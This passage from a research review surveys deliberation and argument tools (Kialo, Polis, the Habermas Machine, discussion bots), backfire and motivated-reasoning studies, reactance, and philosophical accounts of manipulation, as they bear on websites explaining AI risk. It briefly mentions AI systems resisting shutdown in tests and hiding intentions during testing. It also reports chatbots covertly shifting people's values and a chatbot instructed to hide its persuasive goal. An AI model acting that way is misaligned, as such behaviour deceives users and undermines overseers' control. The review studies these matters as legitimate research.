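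Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler display in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*. They gave 212 people with strong views on a topic, such as school uniforms, 18 comments that made three arguments for each side. Some people also saw a summary of the arguments for and against. The summary made no clear difference to how well people remembered the arguments they disagreed with. But people who didn't see it showed no bias towards remembering their own side's arguments either, so the summary had little bias to correct.

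### Making a map and reading one

The best results for argument maps come from teaching people to make them. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students turned passages from philosophy papers into maps. The students worked in small groups, made more maps on their own and revised them after detailed feedback. The course took roughly 100 hours, with a three-hour class and about five and a half hours of exercises each week.

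The students took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of the course. The 105 seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and 56 other students by 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A grader who didn't know which course each student had taken also gave higher marks to 15 of their essays than to 44 from an introductory lecture course (d = 0.87).

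Cullen's team couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, though they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted to join but found it full. A bigger problem is that the comparison students had no equally intensive course in analysing arguments without maps, so the benefit may have come from the practice and feedback, with the diagrams adding little.

Visitors to an AI risk website would read a finished map for a few minutes and get no feedback, so these effect sizes can't be used to predict how much a map would help them. When Cullen and colleagues published these results, they were already running laboratory experiments to test the diagrams themselves. Some participants answered questions about an argument while looking at a map, and others did so while reading the same information in words. A website could also ask visitors to do a little of the mapping. For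 example, before showing its own map, it could ask them which step of the argument a kill switch is supposed to block.

### What a tree leaves out

Cullen's students learned to put claims that work only in combination under one bracket, as a single reason, and to give separate brackets to claims that support the conclusion independently. Kialo's trees don't show this distinction. The five steps of the argument for AI risk work only in combination, so the argument fails if any one of them is refuted. If someone entered them on Kialo as five pros, they would look like five separate reasons, and a reader who refuted step 4 would seem to have four left to deal with.

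A tree can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 10% chance and then sees two pros, each of which would double the odds. The reader's estimate should rise to about 31% if the pros are independent, but only to about 18% if both rest on the same experiment, because the second then adds nothing. Because each claim on Kialo has only one parent, a writer has to repeat evidence that bears on two claims. If the experiment turns out to be flawed, someone has to find and correct every copy. A map with labelled links, such as "relies on this study", could flag all the affected claims at once.

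Forecasts also fit the format badly. One person might argue that human-level AI is close because computers can already match the brain's computing power. Another might reply that training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one, and that enough computing power for that is 30 years away. A tree would label the reply as a con but not show that it moves the forecast by decades. The AI Safety Camp's map of the doom debate does calculate with readers' numbers, but it leaves out most of the arguments.

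Short claims also leave little room for evidence. One critic complained that Kialo's debate about limits on free speech was almost entirely one-sentence value judgements, with hardly anything about what had happened when governments imposed such limits. In a debate about AI risk, "present harms should come first" fits in a sentence, but a reader judging whether AI systems resist shutdown needs to know what the testers told the system to do. An argument tree can still work as an index if each claim links to a page with that detail.

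### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis shows how people are divided instead of how arguments connect. Participants read short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which prevents a few people from filling the page with a quarrel. The software then groups people who voted alike and picks out the statements that divide the groups and those that every group supports.

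Suppose 60 worried people and 40 sceptics vote on two statements about AI:

| Statement | Worried people who agree | Sceptics who agree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction this century | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Outside experts should test powerful AI systems before release | 80% | 75% | 78% |

An ordinary poll would report majority support for both statements, but Polis would show that the first splits the groups and the second has support in each.

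In 2015, Taiwan used Polis in a vTaiwan public consultation on how to regulate Uber. Opinion was sharply divided, but the process encouraged participants to look for common ground and led to regulations the parties could work with. This outcome can't be credited to Polis alone, because the consultation also included meetings with the people affected, and there was no similar consultation without Polis for comparison.

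Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's views. For example, people worried about AI might want outside testing to prevent an AI takeover, while sceptics might want it to catch biased decisions. Both groups would support testing but disagree about what to test for. Polis could help the makers of an AI risk tool find out which statements divide its readers, but it can't answer a reader's objection.

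### How the Habermas Machine drafts common ground

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a statement that a divided group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. About five people each write a paragraph in private, giving their opinion on a question and their reasons.
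2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better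 at summarising the group's opinions fairly.

People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by the difference between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scored 60 and a group split three to two scored 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups.

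Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores didn't change, so seeing other people's opinions was not enough. Groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the benefit comes from having a good shared statement, whoever writes it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Deliberation may likewise shift newcomers' views on AI risk but have little effect on people who have argued about it for years.

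A statement that everyone endorses may also leave out the real disagreement. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a worrier who gives it 25% could both accept that AI "needs careful oversight" and learn nothing about why they disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest finding common ground first at tables of ten people, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can check each stage. The system doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can produce an inaccurate statement.

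Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussions steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. An AI risk tool could avoid part of this problem by using the same drafting and voting to describe the disagreement. Sceptics and worriers would vote on which draft best stated what they disagree about, without either side having to change its position.

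Deliberation platforms still require people to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This could make it easier to consult busy people on a policy, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to help readers understand an argument.

### Bots that join a discussion

A bot can also add arguments that a group has missed. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from 66 experts, picked one that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

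In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups averaged 16.6 when the bot was labelled "AI Moderator", 17.4 when it was labelled "Moderator" and 15.4 without it. The difference between the two labels could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that telling people the moderator was an AI reduced the number of arguments they raised.

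The gain of one or two arguments is smaller than it sounds, because the bot had introduced three. The researchers didn't count the bot's own messages, but they did count its arguments when participants took them up, so some groups may have only repeated what the bot told them. Participants with the bot also tended to feel that the discussion represented people's views less well, perhaps because its suggestions interrupted the conversation. The experiments didn't test whether anyone's opinion changed.

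People can also overrate a deliberation tool. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real money between charities, with or without an AI facilitator. Participants preferred having the facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it didn't significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal. It also shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The makers of an AI risk tool therefore can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that a facilitator is neutral.

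Preparing people for a discussion looks more promising. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

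The chatbot groups then had better discussions than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27), and the benefit was largest where members disagreed. A language model judged quality by whether people justified their claims and treated counterarguments with respect, not by whether they reached more accurate conclusions. Still, whycare and AISafety.info's chatbot ask users little about what they believe, and could easily add these questions.

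### When the AI takes the user's side

A chatbot that agrees with people may leave them less open to other views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them or stayed balanced. People the chatbot had opposed changed their opinions more in the later discussion, but they trusted the chatbot less. People it had supported used more agreeable language with their human partner. With so few participants, this is tentative evidence that agreement led to less change, and it doesn't show that agreement made anyone more extreme.

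*DeliberationBench* (2026), a larger study, compares 4,088 AI conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public read balanced material and discuss it. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no sign that the AI conversations did. Opinions became slightly more polarised after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group.

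One remedy is to have the AI argue the other side while people defend their own. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied 527 Americans, most of whom argued with a chatbot about a political issue. People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who had to argue against theirs (d = 0.20). This approach suits branching tools, where readers normally begin with an objection they hold.

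Another approach is to have two AIs argue with each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who watched such debates became about 15 points more confident in the correct answer, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. A single AI adviser moved people with mainstream beliefs about 13 points away from the truth. Nobody can repeat this test directly on the extinction question, because its correct answer isn't known. But the result favours a tool that shows both sides over one that argues a single case, especially when the tool's maker might be wrong.

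### Design choices for an AI risk tool

These tools differ in ways that matter for a website about AI risk:

| Tool | Who may add an objection | Does it show how strong each argument is? | Can people see how others are divided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kialo | Any user, if a moderator accepts it | Yes, through impact votes | Yes, by comparing different users' votes |
| Polis | Any participant | No, only how many agree | Yes, by group |
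| Habermas Machine | Participants, in private | No | No, they see group statements |
| Vuk's discussion bot | Participants, and the bot from a list | No | Only from what people say |

Letting readers add objections helps a tool cover doubts its makers didn't think of, but who approves those objections matters just as much. If all the editors are worried about AI risk, they may reject an objection as confused when they only disagree with it, so at least one sceptic should help decide.

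An argument's strength is harder to show, because votes depend on who visits the site. Suppose 150 worried readers and 50 sceptics rate a reply about kill switches, and 90% of the worried readers but only 20% of the sceptics find it convincing. The overall approval rate would be 72.5%, even though the reply was meant for sceptics and most of them rejected it. The site should show the sceptics' approval rate separately, along with their most common reason for rejecting the reply.

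That would also let readers see where others disagree, as Polis does. This may help them find the point their own view depends on, but the groups in Tessler's experiment that only read one another's opinions came no closer to agreement.

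## Do these tools harden the views people arrive with?

Experiments since 2010 suggest that good answers to sceptics' objections rarely make them more sceptical. Poor answers might, and a tool that argues only one side can make the views of people who already worry about AI more extreme.

These tools could leave both sceptics and worried readers more confident than they came, without either meeting a strong argument against their own view. Suppose a sceptic looks through the objections and picks the one about kill switches, which they have argued about many times. The reply assumes a superintelligent system, which they don't expect anyone to build, so they reject it. They decide that if this is the best reply available, the rest of the case is probably no better. Someone who already worries about AI might instead open every branch to collect replies for the next argument at work.

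### The backfire effect

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the mistaken belief. Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made the idea famous. In autumn 2005, they had 130 students read a mock news report in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some copies added that an official US report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who saw the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who didn't see it. Among the other students, the figures were 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

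Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that people argue back in their heads and can end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. A visitor who types rebuttals to a chatbot may be doing the same.

With so few conservatives in the sample, a handful of different answers would have erased the result. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a revised version in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe the weapons had existed. One possible reason is that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its justification for the war, so conservatives could give up the belief and still support the invasion.

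Other researchers looked for backfire and mostly did not find it. The political scientists Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that months of work with thousands of people had produced no consistent evidence of it. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports that in a later book they tested more than fifty corrections and found no case of backfire. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, now calls the effect "extremely rare in practice" and says that press coverage exaggerated the original finding, which appeared in only two of five experiments.

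Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offer a reason why corrections sometimes seem to backfire by strengthening belief in false claims. They asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for some of them, and asked everyone again three weeks later. In the first of two experiments, about 13% of people who saw corrections raised their rating of a typical claim by at least two points, compared with 24% of those who saw none. Such increases can therefore look like backfire even when the corrections didn't cause them.

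Corrections seemed to backfire most on claims that people rated inconsistently even without one. Contrary to the usual theory, they were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important or believed strongly.

A stated risk probability is especially prone to measurement error because it is a single answer to an unfamiliar question. An earlier review, *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. Studies that measured belief with one question produced 81% of the reported cases, although only half of the measures used a single question. Some of the 15% of people who lowered their estimates in AI Impacts' largest poll may also have given a different number the second time without changing their minds. Asking several questions about the same belief would reduce this error.

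Some researchers also worried that a correction could spread a myth by repeating it, which would be a problem for any tool that shows readers a menu of objections. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a 2023 replication, failed to reproduce an earlier finding of this effect. It even included a version that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, which should have been the most likely to backfire.

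### Disliking an argument and learning from it

People can resist an argument without moving in the opposite direction. Motivated reasoning means judging arguments more leniently when they favour a conclusion one already wants. The political scientists Taber and Lodge reported evidence of it in 2006. Guess and Coppock (2018) summarise this work in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* as showing that people rate arguments for their own side as stronger, put effort into rebutting the other side's, and seek out information they expect to agree with. Taber and Lodge concluded that people often can't avoid being influenced by what they already think.

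Coppock argues that people learn from arguments against their views even though they dislike them. In one experiment, some participants read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. In an online sample, support for the tax was higher among those who read the article than among those who didn't, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and 0.5 points for Democrats. Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel" because opposed groups start far apart and move in the same direction by similar amounts.

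The Republicans moved about twice as far, though, so "parallel" overstates the similarity. A mild form of motivated reasoning would produce the same result. Wood and Porter also told Poynter that they weren't rejecting decades of research on motivated reasoning, and that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

The clearest test, by Guess and Coppock, repeats a famous 1979 study in which students read mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. But the students were judging their own change of mind, and they all saw the same evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock updated the materials and randomly varied which way the evidence pointed. The table compares people who read two reports that the death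 penalty reduces crime with people who read two reports that it increases crime.

| Difference on a seven-point scale | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it reduces crime | About 1 point | About 1 point |
| Support for the death penalty | About 0.7 points | About 0.2 points |

Both groups learned the same amount from the evidence about crime. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight details without changing the conclusions.

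In an AI risk tool, an "implausible" vote on a reply doesn't prove the reply had no effect. A reader of Trötzmüller and Gates's guide could reject the answer about kill switches and still leave slightly less sure that kill switches will work.

These averages could hide some readers who moved the other way. If 80% of readers raised their estimate by five points and 20% lowered it by five, the average would rise by three. Guess and Coppock acknowledge they can't rule out backlash in some individuals. They checked whether opinions became more spread out, which backlash would cause, and found some signs of this in the minimum wage experiment. But opinions can also spread out when everyone moves the same way by different amounts.

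Coppock also excludes messages about which groups hold which positions. Hearing that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. An AI risk tool that opened with endorsements from one party's politicians could therefore push Republican and Democratic readers further apart, even if its arguments alone would not.

### Conceding the point and keeping the conclusion

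Opponents of the death penalty became more convinced that it reduces crime but hardly more supportive of it. This could be motivated reasoning, but it could also be consistent. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they think the state should never kill has no reason to change their mind when they become convinced that executions deter murder.

Nyhan describes several ways people accept a fact but keep their opinion, such as blaming someone else for what happened or doubting the source. A reader who accepts that an AI system resisted shutdown in a test could decide that the testers set it up badly, or that the company published the result as advertising. Either might be true, so the explanation alone doesn't show that the reader is reasoning badly.

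The same can happen three times in a row. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that someone will build a power-seeking AI system capable of causing a catastrophe and a 2% chance that people would then fail to stop it, for an overall estimate of 1%. The reader trusts four safeguards: off switches, companies' kill switches, safety testing before release, and governments, which they expect to shut down data centres after the first serious accident. They also think any system able to defeat a government would defeat the other three safeguards.

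| What the reader concedes | Chance that people fail to stop the system | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 1% |
| A capable system could get around its off switch | 2% | 1% |
| Today's kill switches may not work on future systems | 2% | 1% |
| A system could hide its intentions during testing | 2% | 1% |
| Governments might react too late | 20% | 10% |

The first three concessions are sincere, and the arithmetic is correct. The other safeguards work only when governments would also have succeeded, so losing them doesn't raise p(doom). A tool that counted concessions would record three successes, while one that measured only p(doom) would record three failures. If the reader left before the fourth reply, they might feel that their view had survived a serious test.

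Readers who concede an objection but don't change their estimate of the risk may have other reasons for it, or they may be motivated reasoners who think of a new objection each time an old one fails. Asking them beforehand how much conceding the objection would change their estimate would help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a reader predicts that their estimate would rise to 10% if they no longer believed we could just switch an AI off. If they then concede that point and stay at 1%, they have something to explain, which they wouldn't if they had predicted no change.

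In the conspiracy dialogues, people lost confidence in the theory itself as well as in the evidence they had cited for it. But they had been asked what convinced them, and their answers are a better guide to what their belief depends on than an objection chosen from a menu.

### What a poor reply costs

Experiments that test whether corrections backfire nearly always use accurate corrections. In these experiments, people rarely become more convinced of a falsehood after reading a good answer, but that is reassuring about a tool only if its answers are good.

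A poor reply can reasonably make a sceptic more sceptical. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that worried experts are right about kill switches. The reader expects a convincing reply 80% of the time if the experts are right, and 30% of the time if they are wrong. A convincing reply would raise the reader's estimate to about 23%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to about 3%. A bad answer from people who should have a good one is evidence that no good answer exists, so the reader isn't just protecting a cherished belief. Lowering the estimate this way would be a mistake only if the reader overestimated how much effort went into the reply.

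Costello and colleagues found that their conversations were not detectably less effective for people who were more certain of their theory, and even the most certain fifth of participants became less sure. People who considered the theory very important to their worldview moved 9.8 points more than a control group, and everyone else moved 14.7 points more, but that difference could be chance. The number of counterarguments people had heard before did not clearly matter either.

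The quality of those counterarguments may have mattered. The effect shrank by about 3.5 points, roughly a quarter of its average size, for each standard deviation lower that people rated the strength of earlier counterarguments. This finding is tentative, because the researchers tested more than ten such factors after seeing the data, and under one of their two statistical methods, the data were slightly more consistent with no relationship.

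Even if the relationship is real, it has two possible explanations. Weak counterarguments may have taught people to expect little from the next one, or people who are hard to persuade may call every counterargument weak. A weak reply on one page would reduce the effect of a strong reply on the next only if the first explanation is right. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some sceptics a weak reply before a strong one.

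### Who reads what

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose what people read, whereas visitors to a website choose for themselves. Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist much more because corrections don't reach the right people than because they backfire. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

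AI risk tools seem to have a similar problem. Trötzmüller and Gates released their guide first to people already interested in AI safety, and many of whycare's early users apparently agreed with it before they used it. Nobody has published a good survey of who uses these tools, so it is unclear how many convinced sceptics they reach.

Differences in what people read can widen the gap between groups' views even if everyone responds to each answer in the same way. Suppose every answer on a site raises any reader's estimate of AI risk by two percentage points. A worried reader who starts at 30% and reads five answers ends at 40%. A sceptic who starts at 5% and leaves after one answer ends at 7%. The gap between them grows from 25 points to 33.

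If persuasion is parallel, meaning that people move in the direction of whatever they read, then worried people who read only arguments for worrying will become more worried. In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, supporters of a higher wage who watched two videos in favour wanted a minimum about $1.40 higher than supporters who watched one video on each side. Some of that difference may have come from the specific amounts the videos mentioned, but supporters clearly had room to move further.

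Free choice might also let readers avoid the points that would trouble them most. The GMO experiment from Altay's team gives some evidence against this, since people tended to pick the arguments they felt most strongly about. But a strongly held objection can be one the reader has practised defending, and the experiment doesn't show whether people skipped replies they expected to be good.

Guides that ask for a vote on every page may also lead readers to defend an answer simply because they have given it. Nyhan and Reifler deliberately didn't ask about people's beliefs before the correction, because they expected a first answer to anchor the second and so weaken the correction's effect, whether it worked or backfired. By that reasoning, recording votes would make readers less likely to change their views in either direction.

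The conspiracy dialogues suggest that any hardening is limited. Participants had already recorded their belief, and most groups still lowered their ratings by ten points or more. But they gave those ratings privately, whereas Trötzmüller and Gates's guide keeps the reader's past votes visible and compares them with other visitors'. No experiment has tested whether showing votes this way makes people more stubborn.

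A 1950s study of a doomsday cult, quoted by Coppock, predicted that people who had taken irrevocable actions for a belief would often hold it more firmly after it was proved wrong. A career spent building AI, or warning about it, is much closer to that kind of commitment than clicking "disagree" in one of these tools.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct way to avoid wasted concessions is to ask for the crux first. The tool could list the steps of the argument and ask what the reader's estimate would become if they changed their mind about each one separately. The reader in the example above would answer 1% each for off switches, kill switches and testing, but 10% for governments, so the tool would start with governments.

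Nobody has compared asking readers for their crux, the answer that would change their overall view, with giving them an ordinary menu. The conspiracy dialogues show that asking for people's reasons and then answering them can work well, but every version included that question, so its separate effect is unknown. The GMO experiment and Brand and Stafford's vaccine experiment found no clear benefit from letting people choose their own answers, though neither had people identify their crux. Readers may also misjudge their crux, so the tool should let them revise it.

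Makers could limit the harm from poor replies by testing each reply on sceptics and removing the ones they find weak. This would be worth doing even though the evidence that weak replies do lasting damage is tentative. The choice is harder when an objection has no good reply. O'Keefe's review suggests that leaving it unanswered makes the case less persuasive, and a bad answer could do the same. Makers could instead concede that the objection is good and explain how much of the argument would remain if it were right. This is the honest option, but its effect on readers is unknown.

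For readers who already worry about AI, the tool could end each branch with the best sceptical reply. The minimum wage experiment suggests that hearing both sides would leave these readers with less extreme views than hearing only their own. They would also be better prepared to talk to the colleague they want to convince.

Nyhan recommends reducing partisan cues and emphasising evidence that is hard to deny. The effect of group cues on opposed voters supports the first recommendation. The second is harder to follow for AI risk because much of the case is a forecast. Still, a documented test of a real system is harder to dismiss than a thought experiment.

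A guide could make votes less binding by asking readers how confident they are, from 0 to 100, instead of whether they agree. A reader whose confidence in kill switches drops from 90 to 75 can then record that small change without switching sides.

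## When is such a tool manipulative, and when does it only feel so?

A tool is manipulative if it changes people's minds by undermining their reasoning or by hiding how it influences them. Readers can't reliably tell when this is happening, because people sometimes resent fair arguments and enjoy misleading ones. The main danger of a branching tool is that its choice of objections can give a false picture of the debate even when every reply is true, which makes the problem especially hard to notice.

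### Why a fair argument can feel like pressure

According to Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, people who feel someone is threatening their freedom want to restore it. If the threat comes from a message, rejecting the message is an easy way to do so. Researchers usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message.

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) describes an experiment with 190 Americans who hadn't completed their COVID-19 vaccinations. Some saw a post with the words "You MUST get" a vaccine, and others saw one with the words "please choose to". People felt that the forceful version threatened their freedom more (3.97 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale). Those who felt more threatened had more reactance, and those with more reactance thought less of the vaccines. These last two links are only correlations, and people who already disliked the vaccines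 probably resented the post more. Adding a joke about arcade ball pits didn't make the order feel less controlling.

A forceful tone seems to reduce persuasion only slightly overall. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.21 between controlling language and anger, and of −0.23 between anger and persuasion. Multiplying the two suggests a correlation of about −0.05 between controlling language and persuasion through anger, which is an effect size of 0.1. Messages about what people could lose caused no more reactance than messages about what they could gain, which is mildly reassuring for tools about a catastrophe. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a similar review of health messages, found that results varied a lot between studies.

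A tool's format may also cause resistance. Trötzmüller and Gates worried enough about offering a few options and then "lots of text" to wonder whether the harm might outweigh the benefit. Readers whose objection isn't listed have to pick the nearest one, and may then read a rebuttal of something they don't believe.

The guide lets readers skip the rebuttals, but this may do little for a tool that is already polite. Earlier research cited in *Two Sides of the Same Quip* found that reminding people the choice is theirs reduces reactance mainly when the message is forceful. Tone seems to matter for chatbots too. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports that people felt direct feedback from a chatbot threatened their freedom more than polite feedback did. Still, Brand and Stafford's participants thanked them, so prepared text doesn't have to cause resentment.

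### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) describes a calmer kind of resistance. People learn how persuaders work, and when they recognise a tactic, they start to ask what the persuader wants and whether to go along with it. A tool with a gentle tone could prompt this scrutiny even if it made no one angry.

Most of the evidence comes from marketing. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that persuasion knowledge (people's understanding of how others try to persuade them) usually makes people resist more and judge marketers less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues reviewed 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosing sponsorship made people think less of the brand. Makers of AI risk tools might therefore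 expect readers to resist more and think less of them if they are open about their aims.

Telling people that an AI wrote a text barely reduces how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some readers that an AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and named no author to the rest. The messages moved people by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference.

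Disclosing the aim is another matter. In Costello's conspiracy experiment, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, but the estimate was loose enough to allow for a loss of about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a loss of that size in a larger test. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign:

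- With no label, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy.
- With a prominent label saying that they were talking to an AI, they moved 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had realised this anyway.
- With the same label, a warning that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and a copy of its instructions, they moved 6.3 points.

People who saw the full disclosure argued back more in their heads and felt colder towards the chatbot. Their anger hardly rose, so the result fits the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

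An AI risk tool that is open about its goal might lose less than half of its effect. The disclosure in this experiment told people that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, and most people would trust a speaker less after learning that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate this loss of trust from the effect of disclosing the goal itself. They cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure adds little when the intent is already obvious, as it would be on a website that openly campaigns about extinction. But everyone in the experiment had to stay for at least two rounds of chat, so the results don't show how many ordinary visitors would read the warning and leave.

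### When the feeling is wrong

All three groups in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study used the same chatbot, but people who saw its instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The group that knew most about what the chatbot was doing felt the most manipulated, so a tool maker who wanted to minimise that feeling would have a reason to hide the instructions.

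Some people also feel manipulated when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which people with a stronger urge to make sense of their surroundings saw persuasion where it existed and also where it didn't.

Failing to notice manipulation may be more dangerous than suspecting it where there is none. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot tuned to shift people's moral judgements succeeded, although 53 participants found it no more convincing or likeable than a control chatbot. The researchers conclude that people weren't aware of the influence. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, since they don't show whether participants noticed the chatbot steering them. But the conclusion fits Hackenburg and Wagner's finding that people's suspicion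 of a persuader was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

### Two accounts of manipulation

One philosophical account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this leaves out exaggeration and guilt trips, which people can think about as they happen. This definition would also exclude almost every branching tool, since readers who weigh an argument are using their reason. Widening it to cover all non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

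A more useful account is that manipulation makes people reason worse. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones. On this view, a tool maker who thinks a survey of experts is weak evidence, but puts it first because it persuades people, is manipulating them, while one who believes the survey is good evidence is at worst mistaken. Other philosophers think giving bad reasons is manipulative even if the persuader believes they are good.

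Robert Noggle adds that a manipulator can draw people's attention to something that matters less to their decision. A menu could do this by listing the weakest objections first. Its maker might reply that some objection has to come first, but the encyclopedia answers similar defences with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door.

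*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate. By these definitions, a tool that states its aim and shows its arguments mostly uses rational persuasion, even if readers find it annoying.

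Whycare's questions about age and profession are harder to judge. An engineering example helps a visitor who is an engineer understand. But a tool that dwelt on dying children to frighten someone who had told it they were a young parent would be exploiting a vulnerability, and the influence would be hidden if the parent didn't know why the tool had asked.

One difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that many people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, though the teenager hides nothing. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, also argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative tool reduces autonomy. They can't do this only by measuring changes in belief, because a good argument changes beliefs too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation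 as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. It uses changes in belief to see whether exposing manipulation weakens it, which makes sense for a chatbot designed to manipulate.

The two accounts give different verdicts on some features of a tool:

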